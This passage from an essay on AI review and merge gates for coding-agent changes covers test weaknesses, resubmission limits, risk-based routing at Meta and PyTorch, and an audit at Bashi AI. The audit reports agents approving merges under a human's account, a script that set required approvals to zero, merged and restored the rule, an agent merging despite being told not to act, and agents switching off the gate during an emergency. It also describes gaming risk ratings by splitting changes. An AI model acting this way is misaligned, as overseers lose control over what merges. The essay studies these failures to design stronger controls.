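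All 14 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and Astropy, so the rate could be very different elsewhere. A smaller sample from another collection, R2E-Gym, gave a similar result, with a wrong patch accepted in 4 of 16 usable tasks.

Rajan also looked at 134 earlier model submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the pass rate was about 14 percentage points higher on the weak tasks than on the others. Wrong solutions that pass would produce this gap. But every submission covered the same 49 tasks, so some other feature of the 14 weak tasks could also explain it.

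Tests written by an AI can also be wrong. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 tasks that needed repair, and an LLM judge, which decided whether the tests would catch the wrong patches, considered 10 of the tasks repaired. When Rajan ran the new tests on the known correct solutions, 65 of 105 failed, so they would have rejected good code. Some expected the opposite of what the program was supposed to do. Removing the faulty tests left only 3 tasks repaired, and letting the model try again raised that to 9. Even 9 may be too high, because the judge still decided whether each remaining test would catch the wrong patch.

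A merge gate has no known correct solution to check against. The company can still require a new test to fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one, and ask a person to confirm that the test expects the right behaviour. For the login change, that person would only need to confirm that after a password change, every other device must sign in again.

The agent must not be able to weaken the test afterwards. Meta's RADAR doesn't automatically merge changes from agent tasks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't change the testing machinery without human oversight. But legitimate changes often need new test expectations too, and someone has to approve those. Auditing the tests costs less by comparison, since Rajan spent about $6 on model fees for the SWE-bench sample.

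### Accounts and settings beyond the agent's reach

A required approval protects the login code only if the agent can't give that approval itself. Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines, among other things, how a company controls changes to its software. From 3 October 2026, its merge gate enforced a rule requiring a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Manji checked the rule against GitHub's records for all 263 merges into the main branch up to 16 October, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, and found that every merge complied.

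But for 71 of the 263 (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's signature. In GitHub's record, one colleague appears to have approved another's work, but one agent may have written the code and another approved it.

Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once through a single GitHub account. Some approvals passed on Manji's decision and others left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which were which. As a result, nobody can now tell which of the 71 merges a person decided on. Of those 71, 43 had already reached production.

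The study covers one small team over a few weeks, and its author led that team. It didn't test whether the 71 changes were less safe than the rest. But the same gap could exist at any company whose agents use their owners' accounts.

Those accounts also let agents change the merge rules. On 29 September, before the approval rule held consistently, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Without a technical limit, written instructions did not always stop agents. In August, an agent that Manji had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of 45 corrections that the team turned into standing rules for later sessions, 35 existed only as text.

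Manji mainly recommends giving agents their own identities and requiring approvals from people. On GitHub, an identity that can open pull requests can also review them, so a separate identity isn't enough. The company could list only people as code owners and require an owner's approval before a merge. Agents could still write code, comment and merge, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule, and only people could change the rule. If the company wants a record of who decided, it has to collect decisions through a channel that no agent can use.

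People then have to press the button themselves, which takes time when agents produce dozens of changes a day. They can also press it without reading the changes. One of the Bashi AI engineers usually read much of the diff and relied on review agents for the rest, so the engineer could have missed whatever those agents missed.

The reviewer's settings need the same protection, which Copilot's custom review instructions lack. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes a safer arrangement, in which the team uses the vendor's dashboard to define the risk levels and set the highest one the AI reviewer may approve. An agent that can edit only the repository can't change those settings.

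### A limit on resubmissions

Suppose the reviewer finds the login fault and blocks the change. The agent edits the code so that a password change signs out other web browsers, but misses the mobile app. If the agent can resubmit without limit, it may eventually submit a version that passes with the fault still in it.

The company can limit the number of reviews and ask a person to decide once the limit is reached. The table again uses the strict reviewer and the 1,000 changes, 50 of them unsafe, with each verdict assumed to be independent.

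| Reviews allowed | Unsafe changes approved by the AI, if edits repair nothing | Changes left for a person | Unsafe changes approved by the AI, if 70% of rejections lead to a repair | Changes left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 135 | 10 | 135 |
| 2 | 18 | 42 | 12 | 22 |
| 5 | 34 | 16 | 13 | 0 |

A limit of two reviews looks like a reasonable compromise. It cuts unsafe approvals in the worst case from 34 to 18 compared with a limit of five, and it sends 22 to 42 changes to a person, compared with 135 under a single review. If the agent repairs faults well, the limit makes little difference to safety. No study appears to have compared different limits, and these numbers would change if the reviewer had systematic blind spots.

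Meta is stricter. According to Adams and colleagues, a person's change can't use RADAR once someone has rejected it, and a change that fails any of RADAR's stages goes to human review. Meta's coding agent, RACER, can still retry after a failed build or test. This is sensible because a failed build gives the agent an exact error to correct, while a reviewer can stop objecting even though the problem hasn't been fixed.

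The limit has to apply to the task rather than the pull request, or the agent could get around it by closing a blocked pull request and opening a new one. The person who decides should also see the earlier versions and the reviewer's comments on them, since the fault may be hardest to notice in the last version.

### Deciding which changes need a person

People can't read everything, so the company needs a rule that sends the login change to them and lets a spelling correction through. Meta's RADAR makes this choice on a very large scale. It first sorts changes by what produced them, then applies different conditions to each kind:

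| Source of the change | Conditions for merging without a person | Usual limit on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A script that makes the same fixed edit everywhere | Meta approves the script once | None |
| AI-written edits made in bulk | Fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer must all pass each change | Safest 20% |
| A preset task for RACER | The same, plus a good 60-day record and a daily limit | Safest 20%, or safest 50% for approved tasks with a good record |
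| A person | The same three checks, plus conditions on the author's role and experience | Safest 5% |

Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk-score setting that flags 10% of all changes and catches 60% of the changes that cause production incidents. The other 40% get safer scores, so RADAR doesn't rely on the score alone. Its AI reviewer sorts each part of a change into safe kinds, such as removing unused code, and risky ones, such as an authentication bypass. It approves only if it finds no risk and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Organisations within Meta can choose their own limits, and one in effect skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

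The 30-day login would probably go to a person under these rules, but the reviewer can accept a change in behaviour that it judges correct and low-risk. The company could add a simpler rule that any edit to the login files needs a person's approval, whatever the score. An agent would find it hard to game a list of files, but the list would miss a change to a shared function elsewhere that could also break the login. A risk score might help with those changes.

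Coding agents could also learn to game risk ratings. If small changes described as tidying merge faster, training or repeated selection could favour changes that look small and tidy. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* says the company's agent refuses to approve large pull requests. That is a good precaution, but splitting one risky change into five small ones would get around it unless someone reviews the combined result.

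#### What Meta and PyTorch have published

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than half a million changes, at up to 25,000 a day. Its low revert and incident rates show that Meta can identify many changes that rarely cause trouble, but they don't show how much the AI reviewer adds.

Meta also relaxed one limit on predicted risk from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not get worse. But they give revert and incident rates only for all of RADAR's changes together, which could hide higher rates among the changes that the looser limit let in.

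In its May plan for GreenLight, the system modelled on RADAR, PyTorch (2026) limited automatic approval to pull requests from maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question. The aim was to speed up pull requests that are easy to review without lowering the standard for merging. Anyone else's pull request would still need a person's approval, even if it looked harmless.

No figures on GreenLight's volume or results seem to be public. PyTorch says RADAR's approvals inside Meta have been good, but this supports GreenLight only indirectly because RADAR excludes changes to open-source code. GreenLight's main safeguard is also trust in the author, and Manji's audit shows how an agent can act under a trusted person's name. If a maintainer's agents use the maintainer's account, they may get the same privilege as the maintainer.

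### Random audits and a reviewer that keeps up

A person will review the login change because the rules flag it. The company also needs people to review a random sample of the unflagged changes, since these include any risky changes that the rules missed. Estimating the unsafe rate precisely takes hundreds or thousands of audits, as calculated earlier, but even a few each week can reveal a kind of fault that the pipeline never checks for.

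RADAR uses a form of human check that takes less work. Approved automated changes wait for a set period before they merge, and a person can reject them during that time. Some changes written by people merge immediately and get human review afterwards. A waiting period is weaker than an audit because nobody has to review the changes during it. To know whether anyone did, the company would have to record who looked at which changes.

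Audit findings should go into tests of the reviewer, and those tests will need replacing as the agent improves. In a security experiment in *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer trained against a changing writer reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 59.3% for one trained on fixed examples and 50% for guessing.

Few companies will train their own reviewer, but any company can compare a new reviewer with its current one before switching. A convenient start is a public benchmark, such as the one in *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), which uses representative GitHub pull requests. Past faults in the company's own code are a better test, because developers may have trained their models on the public examples. The company can also run the new reviewer silently beside the old one for a few weeks and have people examine the changes on which the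 two disagree.

Running two reviewers costs more for a while, and a stricter or more lenient replacement will shift the approval rate even if the code stays the same. If the company replaces the agent and the reviewer on the same day, it can't tell which of them caused the shift, and nobody will have measured the new pair's shared blind spots.

### Whether the extra checks are worth it

One could object that this pipeline is slower and more expensive than letting an AI approve the code. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the team began working under the gate. The team also faced a large backlog and other changes in those weeks, so the gate may account for only part of the increase.

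Automatic approval can save a lot of time. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that merge time at the software company Customer.io fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, with no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. This is encouraging for routine changes, but the true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and a fault like the one in the login code may never cause anything the company would count as an incident.

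The human review that AI replaces is also often minimal. According to Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), one in three pull requests in team repositories merged without approval, and 62% of approvals contained no words. Reviewsaur has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a tool that quizzes developers about changes, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. But Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* similarly reports that a large share of pull requests merged without any comments under the company's earlier process.

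An AI reviewer that agents can partly game is still better than no review, as in the first example of revision. The case for using one is much weaker when it replaces a person who would have read the code carefully. Even when a person still reviews the code, an AI review that finds no problems may make them less careful, and Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk.

Vercel argues that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification, which AI does well, rather than agreement on what to build. Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project, has had experience that suggests a limit to this. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. The difference may lie in where the changes come from. An employee at Vercel has usually decided that a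 change is worth making, whereas one account sent DataFusion 12 pull requests in under three hours. For the login change, someone at the company should decide whether customers ought to stay signed in for 30 days, because that can't be determined by testing the code.

Adding too many checks can also make them less effective, because developers bypass slow or noisy tools, as OpenAI warns, and they have a good excuse when a problem is urgent. During an urgent security repair at Bashi AI, scripts run by agents repeatedly switched off the gate to merge individual changes. Seventeen merges broke the rule in those few days, including the one on 29 September. Thirteen were approved afterwards, and the other four never were. A company that expects emergencies could let a named person authorise exceptions and make someone else responsible for reviewing each one the next day.
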